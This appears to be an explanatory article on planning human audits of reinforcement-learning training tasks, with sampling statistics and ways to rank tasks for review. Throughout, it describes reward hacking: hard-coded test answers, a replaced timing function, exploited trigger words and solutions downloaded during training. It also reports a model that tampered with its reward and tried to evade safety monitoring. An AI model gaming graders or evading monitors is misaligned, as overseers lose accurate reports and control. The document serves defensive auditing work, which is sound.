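# Allocating scarce human audit effort across thousands of training tasks

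## What is being reviewed, and why people can review only part of it

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts problems, and the training process reinforces whatever earned a high score. Developers use it to teach large language models mathematics, programming and office work, and one training run can draw on thousands or even millions of problems. People cannot mark attempts at that scale, so programs do. Some programs mistakenly give full marks to work that does not solve the problem, and others reject work that does. In an audit, people check the problems and the marking programs for such mistakes. Since they can read only a small part of the set, somebody has to choose what they read, estimate what the unread part contains, and decide when to stop.

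### Tasks, graders and rollouts

A training task consists of a problem, the surroundings in which the model works on it (files, a browser, a copy of some office software) and a grader. The grader is the program, test suite or judging model that turns the model's work into a reward, often just 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI and found that some use "environment" to mean one task with its surroundings, while others use it to mean a collection of hundreds of tasks.

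In a small invented task, the model must write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader runs the function on three lists, prints the results and compares the printed text with "2", "5" and "6". The model can open the file that holds these tests.

Suppose one rollout produces a lookup table that returns the expected numbers for the three lists and fails on every other list. The grader accepts it. This is a false accept, a reward for work that does not do the task. Another rollout produces a correct function that returns decimals, so it prints "2.0" when the expected output is "2". The grader rejects it, which is a false reject. The task therefore has two flaws, where a flaw is any defect in a task or grader that makes the reward wrong for some work a model could submit. A model that earns its reward through a false accept, as with the lookup table, is reward hacking.

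Both errors occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, mostly marked down over language, formatting or notation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists hard-coding answers to automated tests among the common behaviors of current AI agents. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has spent years reading rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models, describes a customer-support task in which the grader checks only the status of a ticket, so the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. Faults can also lie outside the grader. In another of Auriel W's examples, a simulated sales database returns old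 records, and the reward punishes the model for acting sensibly on them.

The reward changes the model by comparison. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several rollouts of the same task, and each rollout receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely. Say the model attempts the median task eight times. The grader accepts two rollouts, one honest solution and the lookup table, and rejects six, of which five are wrong and one is the correct function that prints "2.0". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Both accepted rollouts get an advantage of about +1.7, and all six rejected ones about −0.6. The update strengthens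 the lookup table exactly as much as the honest solution, and it discourages the correct function as much as the wrong ones. (Had all eight rollouts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.)

### Why a flaw matters more in training than in a test

In a test, wrongly accepting the lookup table makes one score too high but does not change the model. In training, the same false accept rewards the model, which makes it more likely to produce a lookup table on the next attempt. Each further reward makes lookup tables more likely still. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including answers it accepts wrongly.

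Random grading errors do not reinforce themselves in this way. Suppose a grader accepts wrong work at random with probability *a* and rejects correct work at random with probability *b*. Wrong work earns *a* on average and correct work earns 1 − *b*, so the gap between them is 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. Correct work still earns more, so the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when the experimenters reversed 30%.

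A bug in a grader usually appears when the work has a particular property, and a model can learn to produce that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects training in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a computer can always calculate the right answer, and planted one defect at a time in the grader. In one run, the grader also accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving early. In another run, the word was "python", and the model learned to write something resembling Python code with an arbitrary number in a made-up output block. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" defect, and 0.6% with the "python" defect.

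The error rate at the start of training would not have predicted this. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse from defects that at first affected very few rollouts. They also compared a grader that accepts near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepts them on only one side. The one-sided grader accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, yet it produced the worse model, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards over- or underestimation. False rejects did less harm. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved much as usual, after a delay.

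Tests that accept wrong answers do not always harm the trained model, which matters when deciding where to spend reviewing time. Gupta and Joshi report a study of short Python exercises whose tests let some wrong programs through. These tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on fresh problems did not fall, and false accepts did not become more common over 800 training steps. Their explanation is that harm depends on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it at will. This explanation fits the results so far, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

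An experiment on a much larger model suggests that hackable environments can do further harm. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, researchers at Anthropic describe training a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests afterwards, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself. Because they chose the 80 environments for their flaws, the experiment shows what heavy exposure can do but does not establish how much exposure is too much.

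### What an audit counts

The largest published count of hackable tasks covers tasks for agents that work at a command line. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,968 tasks from five public collections. The models saw the task description but not the grader's code, and were told to pass without doing the work. A judging model classed 75% of the 4,848 passing rollouts as hacks and the rest as honest solutions, which gave 323 hackable tasks, or 16% of the total. The team checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no mistaken classification.

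The 16% figure probably underestimates the share of flawed tasks, because it leaves out every false reject and every false accept that three models failed to find in a limited number of tries. It also doesn't measure how often a model would take these shortcuts without being told to look for them.

Even the percentage depends on how tasks are counted. In *Terminal Wrench*, an earlier description of the same data, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) list 331 hackable tasks instead of 323 and note that the five collections overlap. Among the 1,968 tasks, 108 appear twice. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the 323 but not from the total, so the hackable share of the 1,860 different tasks is nearer 17%.

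That discrepancy is much smaller than those that arise when people use "flaws" to mean different things. An audit can count flawed tasks, flawed graders, distinct flaws, or kinds of flaw. A workable rule for telling distinct flaws apart is that two defects are the same flaw if one repair removes both.

The number of flaws can differ widely from the number of flawed tasks. In KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips, all 100 first-level tasks share a grader that measures speed with an ordinary Python clock function. A model can replace that function with one that always returns zero, and the grader then reports infinite speed. One repair to the timing code fixes this flaw in all 100 tasks. A single task can also contain several flaws. Zhong and colleagues describe a task about configuring a virtual display that models passed with fake software packages,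 with a fake process, and with a fake version of the program that reports the screen size. Blocking any one of these methods leaves the other two open, so the task contains three flaws.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes an intermediate case. AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps, with three tasks built from each template. One template asks the agent to send payment requests to colleagues who owe money for a dinner. The tests match requests to colleagues by name but don't count them, so an agent that bills someone twice still passes in all three tasks. A template about adding songs to a queue has the same gap. With one added line per template requiring the right number of new records, the tests rejected all six bad runs and still accepted all six correct ones.

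The last column below gives an invented example in which 400 spreadsheet tasks share one script for comparing tables. The script skips blank cells, so an empty sheet matches every answer key.

| Unit | AppWorld duplicates (Abrich) | KernelBench clock (Zhong and colleagues) | Blank-cell bug (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks | 6 | 100 | 400 |
| Flawed graders | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct flaws | 2 | 1 | 1 |
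| Kinds of flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When 400 tasks share a grading script with one flaw, one auditor may report 400 flaws and another may report one. Counting flawed tasks indicates how much of the training is exposed to wrong rewards. Counting distinct flaws measures the repair work, and identifying flawed graders shows which code needs it. A team also needs to know the kinds of flaw to write guidance for the people who build the next batch of tasks.

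Kinds are also the least settled of the four, because they depend on whose list is used. Bercovich and colleagues use eleven categories. The most common is "hollow implementation", work that passes every test but contains no real logic, which accounts for 2,243 of their 3,632 hacks. Those figures count rollouts, and the categories describe what the attacking model did, so the 2,243 hacks cannot be counted as separate defects.

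### Three hundred hours for 6,000 tasks

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, which sell training tasks, and at AI laboratories large and small, which buy them. Both groups consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One founder said, "It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking." Another said that keeping up quality while increasing volume was the number one bottleneck, and that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work. These are opinions, many of them from people who sell the tasks, and nobody in the interviews measured a flaw rate.

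They also said that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If a task teaches a model the wrong thing, the laboratory has wasted both the price of the task and the money spent on computing.

In this invented example, a team has 6,000 training tasks in 60 families. A family is a group of tasks that share grader code, a template, a source or an author, and so may share flaws. Families average 100 tasks, but the largest holds the 400 spreadsheet tasks with the blank-cell bug. To review a task, a person reads the instructions and the grader, looks at some rollouts, and tries to think of wrong work that would pass and right work that would fail. This takes 45 minutes. The team has 300 reviewer hours, enough to review 400 tasks,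 or one in fifteen. Reviewing all 6,000 would take 4,500 hours.

Reviewers need to know both the subject and the ways models exploit graders, and the interviews suggest that organising such people is harder than paying them. They also need to review every repaired grader again, because it is new code. A single review of 6,000 tasks would take 4,500 hours and cost $450,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, which looks affordable beside the $14.4 million cost of computing for those tasks, at Mechanize's figure. But 6,000 is a modest number of tasks. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) drew on 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks, which would take some 1.65 million hours to review at 45 minutes each.

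The team can use its 400 reviews to find flaws to fix, to estimate how many flaws the whole set contains, and to measure what its reviewers miss. One review seldom serves all three purposes equally well.

To fix tasks, the team wants targeted review, which sends people to tasks that already show signs of a flaw. But if all 400 reviews went to the spreadsheet family, the team could end up with 400 accurate reports of the same bug and learn nothing about the other 59 families.

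The team needs random review to estimate how many of the 6,000 tasks are flawed. In random review, tasks are selected by chance, with known probabilities. Suppose targeted reviewers find flaws in 30% of the tasks they open. The team can infer very little from that rate about the unopened tasks, because the reviewers chose tasks they expected to be flawed. A random sample will usually turn up fewer flaws per hour, but the team can project its result to all 6,000 tasks.

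Both uses leave doubt about the tasks that reviewers passed. The defect in AppWorld's payment task is a missing check, and a person can read every line of the tests carefully without noticing the omission. The detection probability is the chance that a given reviewer finds a given flaw when reviewing the task that contains it. If it is 60% for every flaw, finding 36 flaws suggests that the reviewed tasks contained about 60 and that reviewers missed about 24. To estimate this probability, the team must either have a second person review some tasks without seeing the first person's notes, or plant known flaws and see who finds them. Each of these extra reviews takes another 45 minutes of the 300 hours and will often find nothing new to repair.

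## Random sampling to estimate how many tasks are flawed

Suppose the team sets aside 150 of its 400 reviews, or 112.5 hours, to estimate how many of the 6,000 tasks are flawed. Most mistakes happen before the final calculation, when the team decides what to count and which tasks to review.

### Drawing the sample

The team starts by listing every task that training can use. A task missing from the list can't be selected, so the estimate doesn't cover it. *Designing Household Survey Samples*, a United Nations handbook, gives the general rule that if a survey samples a different population from the one it set out to study, its results apply only to the population it sampled. For example, if a supplier delivers 500 new tasks after the draw, the estimate doesn't cover them. The team should also remove duplicates before drawing the sample, because a task that appears twice on the list has twice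 the chance of selection.

The team writes down what counts as a flaw before anyone opens a task. If reviewers settle hard cases as they meet them, their standard may change during the audit. A strict rule might be that a task is flawed if a reviewer can produce work that the grader scores incorrectly, and running the grader confirms it. The team also has to decide borderline cases, such as whether rejecting "2.0" in the median task counts as a flaw when the instructions never mention number format.

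Then a computer shuffles the list, and the first 150 tasks form the sample. If the team later finds time for 50 more, it takes the next 50 in the shuffled order.

Having an expert choose 150 typical tasks can bias the estimate of how many are flawed. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, examined a similar attempt by the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani, who had to choose which part of the 1921 census to keep. They picked 29 of 214 districts so that the sample's averages on certain characteristics matched the country's, but were disappointed with the results when they used the sample to estimate natural population growth. Neyman showed that their method is generally unbiased only if the quantity of interest has a straight-line relationship with the matching characteristics. When he plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts,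 the line was far from straight. An auditor who picks tasks of typical length and subject relies on a similar assumption about how flaws relate to those characteristics. A flaw rate from tasks chosen for suspicious results, such as the 59.4% that OpenAI found among benchmark problems that a model often failed, can't be projected to the full set either.

Tasks that are hard to review have to stay in the sample. If 10 of the 150 sampled environments won't start, replacing them with 10 that do would probably lower the number of flawed tasks found, because broken environments may well have more flaws than working ones. The United Nations handbook similarly warns that households that don't answer a questionnaire may be completely different from those that do. If reviewers find 30 flawed tasks among the other 140, the team can report a range from 30 flawed tasks (20% of the sample), if the ten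 that won't start are all sound, to 40 (27%), if all ten are flawed.

Reviewers should not see any risk score or earlier complaint about a task. Someone who knows a program flagged a task will look harder at it, so the count of flawed tasks will partly reflect the flags. Putting the random and targeted tasks in one unlabelled queue prevents this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation at the image-sharing site Pinterest. Risk scores there affect a post's chance of entering the sample, and the estimate corrects for this, but the scores are never used to decide whether the post breaks a rule.

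### From 30 flawed tasks to a range

The reviewers find 30 flawed tasks among the 150, so the best estimate for the whole set is 20%, or 1,200 tasks. A different shuffle would have produced a somewhat different number, so the team also needs a range, which Neyman proposed calling a "confidence interval" in a 1934 paper. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value at least 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

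The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval takes the observed rate p̂ from a sample of n and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 30 flawed tasks in 150, it gives a reasonable interval of 13.6% to 26.4%, but it can fail badly when flaws are rare. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with samples of 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one flawed item, where the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592.

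Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, introduced a better method. It tests every possible true rate p and keeps those that would make the observed rate unsurprising, meaning that p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The spread now depends on the rate under test instead of the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

range = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

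where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.2 and n = 150, this becomes (0.2128 ± 0.0653) / 1.0256, or 14.4% to 27.1%. The whole set therefore holds roughly 860 to 1,630 flawed tasks. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the share of defective items in a process, presents Wilson's formula as suitable for virtually any sample size and rate. Its lower limit also can't fall below zero, as the textbook formula's can.

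Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many reviews. If the team used all 400 reviews on the random sample and again found 20% of tasks flawed, the range would run from 16.4% to 24.2%.

The same calculation helps a buyer decide whether to accept a batch of tasks. In NIST's example, a specification allows 10% defective items, and an inspector finds 13% in a sample of 200. The inspector needs only a lower limit here, so z is 1.645 and the limit is 9.6%. Because this is below 10%, the sample does not prove that the batch breaks the specification. It doesn't show that the batch meets the specification either, because the matching upper limit is about 17%. A contract should therefore state whether the buyer must show that a batch breaks the specification or the seller must show that it meets it.

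Estimates for small subgroups have much wider intervals. In another NIST example, 4 defective items in a sample of 20, again 20%, give a 90% interval from 7% to 40%. The team's 150 reviews average 2.5 per family, far too few to rank the 60 families by flaw rate.

### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose instead that 150 random reviews turn up no flaws. The textbook formula then gives a range from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. A better calculation starts from the chance of such a clean result. If a share p of the tasks is flawed, each draw misses the flawed ones with probability 1 − p, and all 150 draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^150. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty:

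p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

If a random sample of n tasks contains no flawed ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the flaw rate is close to 3/n for samples larger than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. A clean sample of 150 is therefore compatible with a flaw rate as high as 2%, or 120 flawed tasks in a pool of 6,000.

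*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Even so, the highest risk consistent with the data ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

The 3/n limit puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A note from the University of York uses 2.5% instead, to match the upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval. That raises the limit for 150 clean reviews to 2.4%, or about 146 tasks. Either convention is fine if the team reports which one it used.

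The team may also have evidence from before the sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for including it through Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states a belief about the rate beforehand and updates it with the data, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose earlier experience is worth about as much as having seen 2 flawed tasks in 20 (formally, a beta prior distribution with parameters 2 and 18). After 150 clean reviews, the 95% upper limit is then 2.8%, or about 170 tasks, instead of 2.0%. Given how many hackable tasks Zhong and colleagues found in public collections, a team would have good reason to doubt that the whole set is free of flaws just because the sample was.

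The rule of three also gives the sample size needed to find a rare flaw at least once. For a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 1% of tasks, the team needs about 300 reviews. For a flaw that affects 0.1% of tasks, or 6 in 6,000, the rule gives 3,000 reviews. The team would actually need about 2,360, because a sample that large covers much of the list, but that is still almost six times the budget.

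Measuring a rare rate takes more reviews than seeing one example. To estimate a rate p to within h on either side, the team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

Dobi and colleagues plan their samples with a version of this formula that leaves out the 1 − p, which makes little difference when events are rare. To estimate each rate to within half its own value, the team would need, by the full formula, 61 reviews for a 20% rate, about 1,520 for a 1% rate and more than 15,000 for a 0.1% rate. Because the list holds only 6,000 tasks, the last two figures fall to about 1,210 and 4,300, still three times and almost eleven times the budget.

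### Dividing the list into strata

So far the shuffle has treated all 6,000 tasks alike. The team can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Yansaneh, in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, advises making the members of each stratum as similar as possible and the strata as different as possible. The team can group tasks only by information it has for every task before the draw, which usually includes the type of grader.

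Suppose a judging model grades 1,500 of the tasks, and ordinary programs grade the other 4,500. The team expects flaws in about half of the model-graded tasks and a tenth of the program-graded ones. The expected total is 750 + 450 = 1,200 flawed tasks, or 20% of the 6,000.

The simplest way to divide the 150 reviews is by size, which gives 38 to the model-graded tasks and 112 to the others. Neyman's paper showed that the most precise estimate comes from dividing them in proportion to size times standard deviation, a rule now known as Neyman allocation. When each task is either flawed or sound, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at a rate of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. A stratum in which nearly every task is sound needs few reviews for its size, because most samples from it would look the same. The calculation is:

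- model-graded: 1,500 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 750
- program-graded: 4,500 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1,350

The model-graded tasks get 750/2,100 of the reviews, which is 54, and the program-graded tasks get the other 96.

Suppose reviewers find 27 flawed tasks among the 54 and 10 among the 96. Pooling the two samples gives 37 in 150, or 24.7%, which is too high because the team oversampled the worse stratum. The correct estimate weights each stratum's rate by its share of the list: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10.4% = 20.3%.

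The table compares the precision of four plans if the true flaw rates are 50% and 10%. In the last plan, the team wrongly expected only 1% of the program-graded tasks to be flawed.

| Plan for 150 reviews | Model-graded | Program-graded | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle of the whole list | about 38 | about 112 | ±6.4 |
| Strata, in proportion to size | 38 | 112 | ±5.8 |
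| Neyman allocation, correct guess | 54 | 96 | ±5.6 |
| Neyman allocation, wrong guess | 94 | 56 | ±6.4 |

Most of the gain comes from dividing the tasks into strata. Neyman allocation adds a little if the guess is right, but here a bad guess wipes out the whole benefit. Neyman recommended sampling in proportion to stratum size for the general case and warned that a wrong adjustment could do worse. A team without good earlier figures should sample in proportion to size, or first review a small pilot sample from each stratum.

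Neyman also argued that a low rate is not a reason to leave out a stratum. In his example, a survey of Polish workers, a large district where few people were workers could hold as many workers as a smaller district where most people were. Similarly, the program-graded tasks have a flaw rate of only 10% but include 450 of the 1,200 flawed tasks.

### Tasks from the same family

Reviewing five tasks from one family is quicker than reviewing five unrelated tasks, because the reviewer learns the shared grader only once. The team might draw 30 of the 60 families and review 5 tasks in each, which again makes 150 reviews. This is called cluster sampling. It usually gives less information than 150 separate draws, because if the first spreadsheet task has the blank-cell bug, the next four will have it too.

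The loss depends on r, the correlation between tasks in the same family. At r = 0, knowing that one task is flawed reveals nothing about its neighbours. At r = 1, all the tasks in a family are flawed or none are. Kish and colleagues (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, use a standard result for the sum of m equally variable quantities. If they were independent, the variance of their sum would be m times the variance of one. Correlation adds m(m − 1)r times that variance, one share for each ordered pair. Dividing the total by m gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

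design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 5 tasks per family and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 150 reviews are therefore worth about 150/3 = 50 independent ones. At r = 1 they would be worth 30, the number of families. (The formula assumes that the families come from a much larger number. Here they make up half of all the families, and allowing for that raises the 50 to a little under 90.)

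*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, extends Wilson's method to complex samples by replacing n with an effective sample size. If 20% of the sampled tasks are flawed and clustering reduces the effective size to 50, the range widens from 14.4–27.1% to 11.2–33.0%, or about 670 to 1,980 tasks. A team that ignored the clustering would report the first range, which is much too narrow.

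The design effect also varies with what the team is measuring, as a United Nations chapter points out. For flaws in shared grading code, which affect whole families, r is close to 1, while for typing errors in answer keys, which are unrelated from one task to the next, it is close to 0. The same 150 reviews can therefore give a poor estimate of the first kind of flaw and a good estimate of the second.

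Neyman advised sampling many small units instead of a few large ones, and thought 3,000 small draws much safer than 30 large ones. He compared the choice to gambling £100 on an even chance. A single £100 bet wins or loses the full amount, but a hundred £1 bets are very unlikely to win or lose more than about £20 in total.

With only 60 families, the team can avoid the problem by sampling from all of them. Yansaneh describes a simple method in which the team sorts the list by family, picks a random starting point among the first 40 tasks, and then takes every fortieth task. This produces 150 tasks, including exactly 10 from the spreadsheet family. The families now act as strata, so the similarity within them helps. Every family of 40 or more tasks is certain to appear in about the right proportion, so differences between families no longer add sampling error. With r = 0.5, the 150 reviews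 give about the same precision as 300 independent ones, six times as many as the formula gives for 30 families of 5.

### From the share of tasks to the share of rewards

All these estimates count each task once, but training may use some tasks far more than others. Suppose the run makes 500 rollouts on each of the 400 spreadsheet tasks and 100 on each of the other 5,600. The 1,200 flawed tasks include all 400 spreadsheet tasks, so they produce 200,000 + 80,000 = 280,000 of the 760,000 rewards, or 37%, even though they are 20% of the tasks.

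Dobi and colleagues make this distinction for Pinterest, where one post may get a million views and another none. They measure the share of views that went to posts breaking a rule:

share = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views of post j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. For training tasks, Cⱼ is the number of rewards from task j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the task is flawed. A team that knows these numbers can calculate both shares from one random sample.

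Unequal weights reduce precision because a few heavily used tasks dominate the result. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 10 spreadsheet tasks at a weight of 500 and 140 others at 100, the effective sample size is 19,000²/3,900,000, or about 93 instead of 150. If the team mainly cares about the share of rewards, it can draw 150 rewards at random from the training log and review the tasks behind them. Heavily used tasks then enter the sample more often and need no extra weight.

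Neither figure measures the share of rewards that are wrong. For example, the median task has two flaws, but its grader correctly accepts an honest solution that prints whole numbers. To estimate that share, reviewers would have to judge individual rollouts drawn from the log. The estimate would cover only errors the model has triggered so far, and a low share early in a run is weak reassurance, given the collapses that Egashira and colleagues saw.

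### Missed flaws and slow progress

The Wilson interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes in classifying tasks. The range of 14.4% to 27.1% therefore estimates the share of tasks that these reviewers would call flawed if they reviewed all 6,000.

The true share of flawed tasks could be much higher than the share reviewers find. An observed rate of 20% fits a true rate of 25% if reviewers catch 80% of flawed tasks, or 40% if they catch half. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that a larger sample does not reduce this ambiguity. In their model, the number of defects that one inspector finds per item depends only on the true defect rate multiplied by the detection probability, so separating the two requires second reviews or planted flaws.

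False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. If a share p of tasks is flawed, and reviewers catch a share d of those but wrongly flag a share f of sound tasks, they will report a rate of dp + f(1 − p). With p = 1%, d = 60% and f = 2%, the reported rate is about 2.6%, and more than three-quarters of the reported flaws are not real. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rare violations, and put more effort into reducing false alarms than into catching every case. Requiring reviewers to confirm each flaw by running the grader should remove most false alarms.

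Random review is also a slow way to find flaws to fix. Finding 30 flawed tasks in 112.5 hours works out to one every 3 hours and 45 minutes. At a flaw rate of 1%, it would be one every 75 hours. A third of the 1,200 flawed tasks are in the spreadsheet family, so about 10 of the 30 reports would describe the same blank-cell bug.

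## Choosing tasks by unusual rewards and pass rates

After 150 random reviews, the team has 250 left, or 187.5 hours. Suppose it spends them on targeted review. Training logs can help it choose tasks, because a broken grader often produces unusual rewards. But a log of 760,000 rewards contains far more unusual ones than people can check, so the team needs to rank them.

### A score for ranking tasks

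One way is to estimate how much harm an hour of review would prevent:

priority = (P × T × H × D) / t

P is the probability that the task has a flaw, T is the number of rollouts training will run on it, and H is the harm per rollout if the flaw exists. D is the detection probability, and t is the review time in hours. The invented figures below compare a task that no rollout has solved with one on which many rollouts earned exactly the same partial score.

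| Term | Never solved | Many identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| P, probability of a flaw | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| T, rollouts | 100 | 500 |
| H, relative harm | 1 | 3 |
| D, detection probability | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| t, hours | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Priority | 64 | 360 |

The second task ranks higher even though a flaw there is less likely and harder to find. The team can measure t reliably by timing its reviews, and it knows T if the run uses each task a fixed number of times. But P, H and D start as guesses, and multiplying them also multiplies their errors. The second task scores 5.6 times as high as the first, but it would lose that lead if its P and H were each 2.4 times too high. The score is good enough to separate urgent tasks from ones that can wait, but small differences in rank mean little.

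The random sample can improve the guess for P. Reviewers don't see the signals while they work, but afterwards the team can check how many of the sampled tasks with a given signal were flawed. If 10 of the 150 had the signal and 6 of those were flawed, P is about 60%. Wilson's formula gives a range of 31% to 83%, which is wide but better than guessing.

T becomes uncertain when the training process picks its own tasks. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 on 30,509 of the 2.2 million available tasks, or 1.4%, so a reviewer who picked tasks from the full list would mostly have read ones that the run never used. Their sampler chose each environment with probability proportional to e^(|g|/0.1), where g is a running average of how fast the environment's reward is changing. A newly discovered exploit makes the reward rise, so this kind of sampler would choose the exploited environment more often.

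H is the hardest term to estimate. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) put known defects back into working simulated websites and trained models on the defective sites. A defect's frequency was a poor guide to how much it hurt learning. The largest drops in success came from defects that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button. Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, found that false rejects did less harm than false accepts. The two results may be compatible, because the model that learned to answer in Chinese could still earn its reward, while a model facing a form with no submit button could not.

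### The Avalon-M1 audits

Avalon-M1 is a 120-billion-parameter model that works as a team of agents. Zarov and colleagues checked its environments before training, but they first noticed many kinds of fault in the model's own rollouts. During training they ran an audit round every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across the 147 environments. For every session they extracted the results, rewards and errors from the logs, and then made four kinds of check:

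- whether any session broke a rule that should always hold, for example by having two final results or an infinite reward
- how many sessions crashed
- whether the text of a session suggested that the model had read the grader or found a published solution
- whether many sessions had the same score, and how the best sessions had earned theirs

When many sessions had exactly the same score, it was usually because a constant answer earned partial credit. In one environment, the model had to build an interpreter, which the grader ran on a set of test programs. An interpreter that gave the same response to every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions received exactly that score.

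Clusters of scores are informative only if the grader awards a range of scores. The median task is scored 0 or 1, so its rollouts cluster at those two values whether or not the grader works. Random guessing can also scatter the scores so that no cluster forms. Zarov and colleagues calculated that in a cryptography environment, a program guessing at random would have scored about 12,200, eight times the score of a partial but genuine solution.

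For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, the team rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and examined what it did. This covered up to 441 sessions a round, between 0.4% and 4.4% of the total. These sessions are a sensible place to look because training reinforces them most. In an environment about building a compiler, one submission looked up stored answers and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. But this check finds no false rejects, and it can overlook an exploit that earns middling rewards. If hundreds of sessions share the top score, selecting by score is no better than picking three of them at random.

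Zarov and colleagues confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run they made 305 fixes in 114 code repositories. The table shows some of the categories, which overlap.

| Problem | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed reference answers | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| Tasks were broken or graded wrongly | 34 |
| Honest work was blocked, or results were hidden | 23 |
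| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The model used an existing tool instead of building one | 15 |
| The model could recover the solution from its surroundings | 14 |

Closing one exploit often led the model to another. After the team removed the solutions from the files of one coding environment, a later audit found that the model had downloaded them from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In the compiler environment, the grader already altered its test programs to defeat stored answers, but the submission described above still matched all 518 altered programs. A different kind of alteration then made the stored answers fail 98.6% of the time. A recent repair is therefore a reason to raise P for a task, at least until someone has looked at new rollouts.

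The audits found many flaws, but Zarov and colleagues don't report how many hours the audits took, how many suspicions proved false, or what a random sample of the remaining tasks would have shown. Readers therefore can't tell from the 305 fixes how many flaws the audits missed.

### Sudden jumps and held-out results

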